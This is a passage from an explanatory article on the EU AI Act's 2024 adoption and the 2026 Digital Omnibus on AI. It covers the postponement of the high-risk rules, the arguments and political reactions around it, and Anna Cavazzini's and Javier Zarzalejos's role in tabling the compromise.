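The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Cavazzini remained chair of IMCO after the European elections. IMCO and LIBE set up a joint working group to monitor how the Commission and the member states implemented the Act. They also jointly led work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026. The two committees adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates for those rules were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

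The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to use these standards to show that their high-risk systems met the requirements. Many national arrangements for supervising and assessing the systems were late too. Recital 2 of the new law, in the Council of the European Union's *Vorschlag für eine VERORDNUNG DES EUROPÄISCHEN PARLAMENTS UND DES RATES* (2026), attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to these delays. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". But they welcomed a new ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. Renew and two groups on the far right thought the simplification did not go far enough.

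The missing standards were a good reason to give companies more time, but the delay also means that people such as job applicants must wait longer for the protection that Parliament had promised them. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, and weakened the duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI. Companies now only have to take steps to promote that understanding. Late standards do not explain these changes, though supporters could reasonably call them simplification.

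In the final stage, Cavazzini and LIBE's new chair, Javier Zarzalejos, formally tabled the compromise on behalf of their committees as amendment 118, which Parliament adopted. Zarzalejos had argued in 2023 for exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, which the Greens opposed. Tabling the amendment does not mean Cavazzini agreed with the delay, since she did so for her committee, and her group had criticised the decision to reopen the Act. Parliament had also voted on the original deal as a single amendment, number 808, in March 2024, so she may well have tabled that one with López Aguilar in the same way.
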